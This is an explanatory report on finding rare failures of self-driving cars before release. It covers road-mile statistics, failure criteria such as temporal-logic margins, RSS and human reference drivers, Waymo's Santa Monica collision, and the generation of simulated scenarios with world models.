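# Finding rare failures of self-driving systems before deployment with simulation and separate monitor models

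## Rare driving failures and the parts of a simulated test

A driving system is the software and hardware that drive a car with no human at the wheel. It includes cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), the computers that interpret their signals, and a planner that chooses the car's path and speed. Before a company puts a new version on public roads, its engineers look for situations in which that version drives badly. They do some of this on real roads and some in simulation, where software computes what would happen to the car on an imagined street. One simulation method uses models separate from the driving system. Some of these models produce the situations, and another judges whether the car drove reasonably. A mature driving system seldom fails, so engineers have to search an enormous range of possible situations for the few in which it does.

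### Corner cases

A corner case is a rare situation, often a combination of ordinary conditions, that the driving system may handle badly. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a person whose hand rests on a pole with a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any training set will contain pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined. Koopman also recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*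 (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the car may do better to turn around even if the lane beside the vehicle is clear.

Researchers define corner cases differently. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), corner cases combine normal operating conditions with something unusual. Many authors treat "edge case" as a synonym, while others reserve it for combinations that are both uncommon and novel. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) requires a relevant object in a relevant place that the driving system cannot predict, so an aircraft crossing the sky does not count. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) measures novelty against the training data and separates new kinds of object from changed conditions such as weather. Under that definition, rain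 stops being a corner case once the training data include it. A list of corner cases therefore applies to one version of one driving system and becomes outdated as the software changes.

### What road miles can prove

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years. El Español reported in *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was adding about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter in late 2026. At that rate, its fleet would meet the same situation about five times a quarter. There are also many such situations, and if a thousand different ones each come up once in 10 million miles, a fleet meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that each event is improbable but their combined risk is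 too large to ignore.

Measuring that risk by driving takes a very long time. Let *r* be the probability of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r* needs enough clean miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 / *r*

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, applied the formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The answer is about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles for harder questions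 and for more common kinds of harm:

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

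These distances seemed unattainable in 2016, when Google's fleet, from which Waymo grew, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles in six years. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million miles through June 2026, and at 50 million a quarter it will have passed 275 million during the summer. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and the table shows why such a difference can be measured with a fleet of this size. Deaths are harder to assess, because the 275-million-mile requirement assumes that none occur, and a single death raises it to about 435 million by the same statistics. Waymo's cars also drove most of their miles in service, after the decision to release them had been made.

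Changes to the software weaken the evidence further. The calculation assumes the same *r* for every mile, which is only true if the same driving system drove them all. After an update, the old miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, which nobody knows in advance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's past record because its software and vehicles keep changing. At its late-2026 pace of driving, Waymo would have to freeze its software for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version, and for about 55 years to show a 20% improvement over the human death rate.

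A fix for a known problem also needs evidence that it works. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones. It made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash count would not have included them.

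### The curse of rarity

Road data have a second weakness for training models. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about these events. In safety-critical perception tasks, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing a data set handle ratios below about a thousand to one. Similarly, Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

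Liu and Feng also describe the problem mathematically. A training program improves a model by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, as an average over a batch of samples. Suppose that harmless samples add nothing to this average in the long run, and that dangerous ones make up a fraction *p* of the data. If the typical size of a sample's contribution is the same in both groups, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/*p* times that of an estimate which counts only the dangerous samples. With one dangerous sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times greater. Liu and Feng say that both assumptions are idealisations, but the variance would still be higher if they held only approximately. The problem gets worse as the car becomes safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

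Training on crashes alone is not enough to fix this. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that training also needs near misses, in which the car avoided the crash, because a model has to learn from good outcomes as well as bad ones. A model that learns to create dangerous traffic for tests has the same difficulty, because ordinary traffic contains few examples of the dangerous situations it should produce.

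### The four parts and one run

The simulated tests described here have four parts. The first is the driving system being tested. The second is a generator, a separate model that produces the scenario, which describes a road, its conditions, the road users on it and what they do over time. The third is a simulator, which computes what happens in the scenario and what the car's sensors would output. The fourth is a monitor, either a model or a set of rules, which checks whether the car's planned or completed actions were acceptable.

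An invented example shows how the parts of a simulated test work together. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 12 m/s (about 27 mph). A van is parked at the kerb just before the crossing, and a pedestrian behind it is about to step out.

1. The generator writes the scenario. The road is dry, it is daytime, and the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s. The pedestrian comes into view when the car's front bumper is 20 m from the pedestrian's path.
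2. The simulator places the car, the van and the pedestrian on the road. Many times a second it computes a camera image and lidar readings and sends them to the driving system.
3. The driving system interprets the data, and its planner chooses a path and speed. The simulator applies the resulting steering and braking to the car, moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second, and computes the next image.
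4. The monitor examines the run and accepts or flags what the car did.

Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s². If it begins to brake half a second after the pedestrian appears, it covers 6 m before braking and 12 m while braking, and stops 2 m short of the pedestrian. If the driving system briefly mistakes the pedestrian for part of the van, and braking begins after 0.8 seconds instead, the car covers 9.6 m before braking, has 10.4 m left, and hits the pedestrian at about 4.4 m/s. The collision results from an ordinary scene with a van, a crossing and a pedestrian, combined with an extra delay of 0.3 seconds.

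Research on testing uses slightly different terms for the same arrangement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, an environment, a safety property the system should have, and an adversary that chooses disturbances to make the system violate that property. A disturbance is anything the tester can vary, such as sensor noise, the weather or the moment at which the pedestrian steps out. "Black box" means that the tester only needs to give the driving system inputs and watch what it does, without having to look inside it, which is often the only practical option for large neural networks.

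Waymo divides its system in much the same way. Its Driver drives, its Simulator builds and runs virtual scenes, and its Critic looks through driving logs for poor behaviour. Another check, on board the car, examines planned paths before the car follows them. Waymo builds the Driver, Simulator and Critic from a single foundation model and presents this as a strength, but it may also lead them to share mistakes, making it harder for one to catch another's errors.

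### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Engineers can also test new software by replay, which means feeding it sensor data recorded by a real car and looking at what it decides. Replay is cheap and uses real images, so it is a good way to check whether the software detects a pedestrian at all. But the recording does not change in response to the software's decisions.

Engineers might have a recording of the crossing in which the car braked after half a second and stopped safely, and replay it to the version that brakes after 0.8 seconds. Two seconds after the pedestrian appears, the recorded images come from a car 2.75 m short of the pedestrian's path that has slowed to 3 m/s. A car running the new version would be 0.3 m away and moving at 4.8 m/s. The replay ends with a safe stop, although the software under test would have caused a collision.

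In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, the next image shows the pedestrian closer, and a simulated pedestrian who can react may step back. Axios' *Playing God (virtually) with self-driving vehicles* (2019) described Nvidia's Drive Constellation, which ran the loop on two servers. One computed the sensor output, and the other ran the driving software and sent commands back. Newer tools can start from a recording and then depart from it. Waymo (2026) demonstrated its World Model, a learned model that generates camera and lidar data, on an event in which a vehicle comes the wrong way down a road. The simulation follows the real event, then switches to generated images while Waymo's car takes evasive action. Everything after the switch depends on the quality of the model that generates it, so a failure there may not be one on a real road.

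### Three aims of a search

Testers can use a simulator to answer three different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Corso and colleagues define all three in terms of **x**, a sequence of disturbances; *f*(**x**), the resulting run; *ψ*, the set of runs that satisfy the safety property; and *p*(**x**), the likelihood of **x** in real traffic.

- Finding any failure, or falsification, means finding some **x** for which *f*(**x**) ∉ *ψ*.
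- Finding the most likely failure means finding, among all such **x**, the one with the highest *p*(**x**).
- Estimating how often failures occur means computing *P*_fail, the probability that a run drawn from *p*(**x**) violates the property.

At the crossing, a search for any failure might return a case where a child sprints out when the car is 8 m away. Braking from 12 m/s takes 12 m even with instant reactions, so the car cannot stop in time. Such an event may be very rare, and engineers may learn little from it about how the driving system reacts. A search for the most likely failure would instead return the case with the walking pedestrian and the late brake, which is probably more useful to fix first.

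Neither result is a failure rate. Suppose the late brake causes a collision in 2 of every million approaches to such a crossing, and fifty other combinations each cause one in every 10 million. The total is 7 per million, and the most likely failure accounts for less than a third of it. Testers also can't get the rate directly from the number of collisions a search finds. A search method is an algorithm that picks the next scenarios to run so as to reach failures sooner. If it produces 40 collisions in 1,000 runs, the 4% mostly reflects how strongly it favored scenarios likely to fail. To turn such runs into a rate, testers have to weight them by how likely each scenario is in real traffic, which requires a believable *p*(**x**) that falsification doesn't need.

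The difference matters most when a search finds no failures. If testers draw scenarios at random from realistic traffic, the rule of 3/*r* applies to simulated runs as well as miles, and about 430,000 clean runs would support a claim of no more than 7 collisions per million approaches in the simulated world. A search that doesn't sample at random yields no such number by itself. In its introduction to these methods, Stanford AI Lab called it an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when the search has found no failure.

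## Deciding what counts as a failure

The results of a search depend on *ψ*, the set of acceptable runs, which testers must define before they start. The same 1,000 runs might contain 4 failures under a loose definition and 400 under a strict one. A driving examiner can leave much of the definition unwritten. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* points out that people presume a human who passes the test has enough common sense for situations it did not cover, but they probably should not presume this of a machine. A computer must also be able to apply the definition, because Waymo runs new software through thousands of simulated scenarios within hours.

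### Collisions as a criterion

The simplest definition is that a run fails if the car hits something, but this accepts a lot of bad driving. A car passes if it stops 5 cm from the pedestrian at the crossing, or if it breaks the law without hitting anyone. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions. It recalled the software in December 2025, but in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it. A car that stops in the middle of a junction whenever its software is unsure might also avoid collisions, but it would block the traffic behind it.

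For other runs, the same definition is too strict. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars. The car can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such positions only by not driving. The child who sprints out when the car is only 8 m away is a similar case. If testers count these runs as failures, a search method will find plenty of them, and engineers will study collisions that no improvement in the car's reactions could prevent.

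Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on how far back the tester looks. A car that passed the van at 7 m/s (about 16 mph) and reacted in half a second would need 7.6 m to stop, so it would not hit the child. But slowing to that speed for every parked van would hold up traffic on many city streets, so testers have to decide how much caution is reasonable. They can use rules about distance and speed, a formula for the safe distance, or a model of what a competent human would do.

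### Rules with a margin

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its operators include G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". If *d*(*t*) is the gap in metres between the car and the pedestrian at time *t*, the rule "always keep at least 2.5 m from the pedestrian" becomes

G (*d*(*t*) ≥ 2.5)

A computer can check this rule and also calculate how close the car came to breaking it. The result is the rule's robustness, or margin. For a single condition at a single moment, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines it as the measured value minus the threshold, so it is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when the car breaks it. For "always", the margin of the whole run is the smallest value at any moment. Suppose the simulator records four gaps as the car passes the pedestrian:

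| Moment | Gap | Gap minus 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 m | 6.5 m |
| 2 | 6 m | 3.5 m |
| 3 | 3.5 m | 1 m |
| 4 | 4 m | 1.5 m |

The margin is 1 m because only the closest approach counts. For "eventually", the computer takes the largest value instead, which suits rules about progress. If the rule is "eventually get at least 10 m past the crossing", a car that stops for good 15 m before the crossing misses the target by 25 m, although it easily satisfies the distance rule. Margins also help in a search, because a run with 1 m to spare is closer to failure than one with 4 m, and a search method can use that difference to move toward failures before it has found any.

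*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) warns that an inaccurate value for one condition makes the margin of the whole rule inaccurate. A rule's wording can also change which drive is judged better. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules, most of them in temporal logic, covering matters such as collisions, clearance, the speed limit, progress and comfort. One rule required the whole outline of the car to stay on the correct side of the road. When they checked only the car's centre point instead, the preferred drive changed in 69 of their comparisons.

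Rules can also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell from the bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A tester judging that manoeuvre has to rank the rules, for example by putting collision avoidance above lane position and lane position above comfort. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with human preferences between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios, and the two agreed about 81% of the time. A much higher figure was unlikely, since the typical individual agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time.

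One disagreement involved several pedestrians who walked up close to the car. Under the rules, it was better for the car to move away, for instance by changing lanes. Most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. The distance rule didn't account for who had closed it.

### Safe distances and responsibility

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does take account of who caused the danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. Under that duty, drivers have to be careful, but they can assume that other people will behave reasonably too. For two cars travelling one behind the other in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

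*d*_min = *v*_r *ρ* + ½ *a* *ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρ* *a*)² / (2 *b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2 *b*_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols stand for the following:

- *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- *b*_min is the weakest braking the rear car applies after that.
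- *b*_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers in the worst case before it stops. The last term is the distance the front car covers if it brakes as hard as the formula allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²:

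*d*_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

This is about two seconds of driving at that speed. A car that gets closer is not necessarily at fault, because another driver may have cut in front of it. Under RSS, fault depends on how the car responds. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has *ρ* seconds and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If another road user behaves improperly, the car must also brake or swerve to avoid them where it can do so without causing a second accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions.

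The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and a car 40.4 m behind can hit it. If testers assume no limit on the front car's braking, they have to treat it as already stopped, and the safe gap grows to 65.4 m. If they keep the 8 m/s² limit but assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or harder instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 22 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that stricter values make the proof more dependable but the driving more timid, and they argue that regulators should set the values.

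RSS treats pedestrians similarly, with priorities that depend on the road. On a residential street, cars have to give way. At a crossing, a car with a green light can pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop. RSS also permits a moving car to assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not step out in front of it, because a car that prepared for the worst behind every obstacle could hardly drive at all.

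### Comparison with a competent human

Testers can also ask what a good human driver would have done in the same scenario. Waymo does this with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is awake, sober and always watching the road ahead. No real person is always this attentive, and Waymo treats the model as a higher standard than the average driver.

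It is difficult to decide when such a driver would react. In a laboratory, the experimenter can measure the time between a signal and the driver's response, but on a road it is often unclear when the signal came. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the response time in NIEON starts when events violate the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as a gradual build-up of surprising evidence. The driver responds sooner when a car ahead brakes hard, because the evidence builds up quickly, than when a conflict develops slowly. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) found that drivers facing an oncoming car tend to wait before they act because they are unsure what the other driver will do, which supports the objection to one fixed reaction time.

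In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it had developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). *Nature Communications* published the research, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, had first described. NIEON is mainly a model of when a driver reacts, combined with a separate model of the evasive manoeuvre. The Reference Driver simulates the whole response, including the choice between braking and swerving and any later change of plan. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

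1. The simulated driver estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead from how large it looks and how fast its image grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines many possible movements of the other vehicle, with more weight on those that follow traffic rules. If the other vehicle has already broken a rule, this extra weight weakens.
3. The program calculates how badly the driver's current plan would turn out in these futures, and adds the result to a running total of surprise.
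4. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. Until then, the old plan continues.

In one simulation, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to reach the threshold, and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 s.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third kind, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 s of those of people in a driving simulator.

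The model also reproduces human failures. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. A driver who could think faster could therefore have avoided some of these crashes. A computer may be such a driver, so judging a driving system by a human standard can mean excusing crashes that it ought to prevent.

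*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used NIEON to judge Waymo's driving system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In separate simulations, Waymo's system and NIEON each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In the 16 conflicts that the simulated drivers entered, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and left a lower risk in all 16 cases.

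With so few cases, a difference of two collisions is weak evidence about how often either would crash. Waymo gave the same percentages in 2022, so they probably describe its software from around that time rather than the publication date. The comparison also covers only what happens after a conflict has begun. In Waymo's earlier study of the Chandler crashes, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn. The 93% figure doesn't include collisions prevented this way. A comparison of this kind also doesn't measure whether a driving system gets into conflicts that a more careful driver would have avoided.

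### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's fast reaction greatly reduced the danger to the girl. Waymo did not publish the calculation with the statement.

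The phrase "in this same situation" seems to mean that the human starts with the speed and position the car had when the girl appeared. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, concerns an earlier decision. NHTSA is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, places the car in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one.

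Those two speed limits make the starting speed important. At constant braking, a car's braking distance is proportional to the change in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 253, while stopping from 15 mph reduces it by 225. A car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. This calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded, and 17 mph was within the limit. Still, a small difference in approach speed could have mattered as much as the difference in reactions that Waymo reported. The model's figure of 14 mph does not establish whether a careful human would already have slowed down.

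### Developers and their own yardsticks

Waymo built the model of the competent driver, chooses which scenarios to run, and decides when the comparison starts. The company has an interest in the result, because a reference driver that is slower to react would make its cars look better. The Reference Driver paper has seven authors, four of whom work at Waymo.

Waymo can reply that its method is stricter than the older one in at least one respect. Traditional response times often assume humans react too slowly in sudden conflicts, and a company that wanted an easy comparison could have kept them. Waymo has also published the work in peer-reviewed journals, where others can check it against data from human drivers, and released the research code under a licence that covers academic benchmarking but not commercial use. Outsiders do examine this kind of work. For example, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based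 Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared measures of surprise with older ones such as the time left before a collision.

This answers the worry about a secret or arbitrary model better than the worry about how Waymo uses it. A researcher with the code can test whether the simulated human reacts too slowly, but would also need Waymo's driving software and scenarios to repeat a comparison with Waymo's cars. Crash statistics provide a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Like other road data, though,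 these figures come too late to help decide on a release.

### The criteria at the crossing

In the pedestrian example, the version that reacts in half a second stops 2 m short of the pedestrian. The rule requires a gap of 2.5 m, so this run has a margin of −0.5 m and counts as a failure, although the car braked promptly and hit nobody. The version that brakes after 0.8 s hits the pedestrian at 4.4 m/s and has a margin of −2.5 m. A version that never braked and hit the pedestrian at 12 m/s would have the same margin, because the gap is zero in both cases. To distinguish these collisions, a tester has to add a measure of severity, such as the impact energy that Chang and colleagues use.

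Under RSS, whether the car is at fault for braking late depends on the response time, *ρ*, that the tester chose. If *ρ* is 0.5 s, the car responded too late and is at fault. If *ρ* is 1 s, it responded in time, and its approach speed was acceptable as long as it could assume that nobody would step out from behind the van. The collision would then not count as the car's failure, even though the car braked late because it mistook a pedestrian for part of a van.

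Comparing the system with a human driver could let the same mistake pass. If the human model begins to brake after 1 s, it has 8 m left and hits the pedestrian at 6.9 m/s, so the faulty driving system does better and passes. The Reference Driver may also be a poor guide to this scene. Schumann and colleagues tested it only on conflicts between vehicles. They note that it still lacks the visual cues a driver uses to notice a pedestrian moving into the street, and that its handling of road users behind obstacles needs further work.

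A car could approach too fast without failing any of these criteria. At 10 m/s instead of 12, even the version that brakes after 0.8 s would have stopped 3.7 m from the pedestrian. Waymo says that the Reference Driver can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, but the three scenarios in the published tests all began with another vehicle moving suddenly or improperly. To catch a car that drives too fast past a parked van, a tester would need a separate rule about speed near places where people may be hidden, or a monitor that can recognise such places.

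## Generating test scenes and traffic with separate models

Once testers have defined a failure, they need scenarios in which the driving system might fail. They can write every detail themselves, start from a recorded drive, or leave most of the scene to a learned model. Leaving more to a model makes them more likely to get situations that nobody at the company thought of, but it also makes it harder to tell whether those situations could happen on a real road.

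### Hand-written scenarios

In the most controlled method, an engineer writes a template and gives a range for each number in it. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used six templates in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one, a child runs into the road from between vehicles that block the view. For pedestrians and cyclists, they varied the car's speed, the other person's speed, the angle of approach, the starting distance and the moment of appearance. A language model turned written descriptions into simulation code, and 94.2% of the code for 200 scenarios compiled without errors.

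The tester knows exactly what changed between two runs and can repeat either of them, but can easily overestimate how much such a test covers. Chandra Shekar and Arab divided their five ranges into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which makes 15,120 combinations. They ran a little over 1,000 scenarios and reported 100% coverage, because each value appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would have achieved the same coverage, since the longest list has nine values. A thousand different runs cover about 7% of the combinations, and corner cases are often combinations. Chandra Shekar and Arab also tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as especially risky, which is a more informative measure.

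A template can also produce only the kinds of events its writer included. For example, changing the parameters of a pedestrian template can't produce a scooter rider who falls into the car's lane. And a scripted pedestrian usually keeps walking at the same speed whatever the car does.

### Recorded drives and reconstructed streets

A recorded drive gives testers a real road layout and real traffic, and they can then alter one road user. Suppose a recording of the crossing shows the pedestrian coming into view 20 m ahead of the car. If a tester makes the pedestrian step out a third of a second later, the car is 4 m closer. With the version of the driving system that reacts in half a second, the car needs 18 m to stop and has only 16 m, so it hits the pedestrian at about 4.9 m/s.

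When a simulation replays a recorded drive, the other road users keep to their recorded paths even if the tested car departs from the original car's path. If the original car braked gently, the driver behind it did too. If the tested car brakes hard instead, the recorded car behind it cannot respond and may hit it. Developers would learn nothing about the driving system from this collision.

The simulator also has to produce camera images from places where the original car never was. Software can build a three-dimensional model of the street from the recording and compute the view from a new position. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the computed images match the recorded ones. This works well close to the original route. According to Waymo, the images break down when the simulated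 route differs too much, because the recording doesn't show some of the surfaces that should now be visible. The far side of the parked van could be one of these. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), a paper from the Chinese carmaker, therefore combines reconstruction with a generative model. Its generated scenes include tigers and horses on the road, as well as rain, snow and fog.

### Learned traffic models

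Testers can get traffic that responds to the car by giving each road user a model of its own. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe behaviour cloning as the simplest way to train one. The training data consist of *N* pairs, each with a situation *s*ᵢ and the action *a*ᵢ that a human driver took in it. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* of the model *π* to minimise the average error:

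*L*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*π*_θ(*s*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

ℓ measures the difference between the model's action and the human's, for example the squared difference in acceleration. In a closed-loop simulation, the model receives the updated situation at every step and outputs a new action, so a simulated driver behind the tested car can brake when that car brakes. Rahmani and colleagues note that older rule-based models reproduce the overall flow of traffic but do not capture differences between individual drivers well.

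A model that copies ordinary traffic will mostly produce ordinary traffic, so it has the problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Small errors can also put a simulated driver in positions that no human in the data reached, where its next action may be even worse.

Most traffic models output only positions and speeds, which is enough to test a planner. But the late braking at the crossing began when the driving system mistook the pedestrian for part of the van. That mistake can't occur if the simulator gives the planner the pedestrian's position. Testers need realistic sensor data to find it.

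### World models that generate sensor data

A world model can generate this data directly. It takes the recent images and the car's latest action and produces the next images, sometimes with lidar readings. For closed-loop tests, it has to generate images step by step, because a clip produced all at once can't reflect braking that the driving system hasn't yet chosen. Errors can build up because each new image depends on earlier generated ones. *HelloWorld* (2026) addresses this in a driving world model with two billion parameters by adapting the model to its own output during training.

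The Waymo World Model is the best-known industrial example. Waymo announced it on February 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says most other companies in the industry instead train simulation models from scratch on their own road data.

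Ordinary video contains no lidar readings, so Waymo trained the model further to generate them in the format of Waymo's own sensors. This post-training is meant to convert what the model learned from video, such as how an animal looks and moves, into distance measurements. Waymo has vast numbers of real images of cars and pedestrians with matching lidar, but presumably little or no lidar data on elephants, which appear in one of its demonstrations. The lidar shape of the generated elephant must therefore be based largely on what the model learned from other objects.

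Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions to see what would have happened if, for example, it had gone ahead at a junction where it had yielded. They can edit the scene layout to move road users, change traffic lights or alter the road, such as by putting the van 2 m closer to the crossing while leaving the rest of the street alone. They can also use language to change the weather or time of day, or to request an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume.

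The model can also convert a video from a phone or dashcam into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results because the scene comes from real footage. The lidar distances are still generated, however, because an ordinary camera does not measure distance. For longer scenes, Waymo uses a version that needs much less computing power.

Waymo's announcement demonstrates all this with examples but gives no accuracy figures, such as an error rate for the generated lidar distances or a count of failures that appeared in generated scenes and then recurred on a real car. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", but outsiders can't check this without the benchmarks. Waabi, a competing developer, does report a realism score, 99.7%, from its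 own comparison of real and simulated drives.

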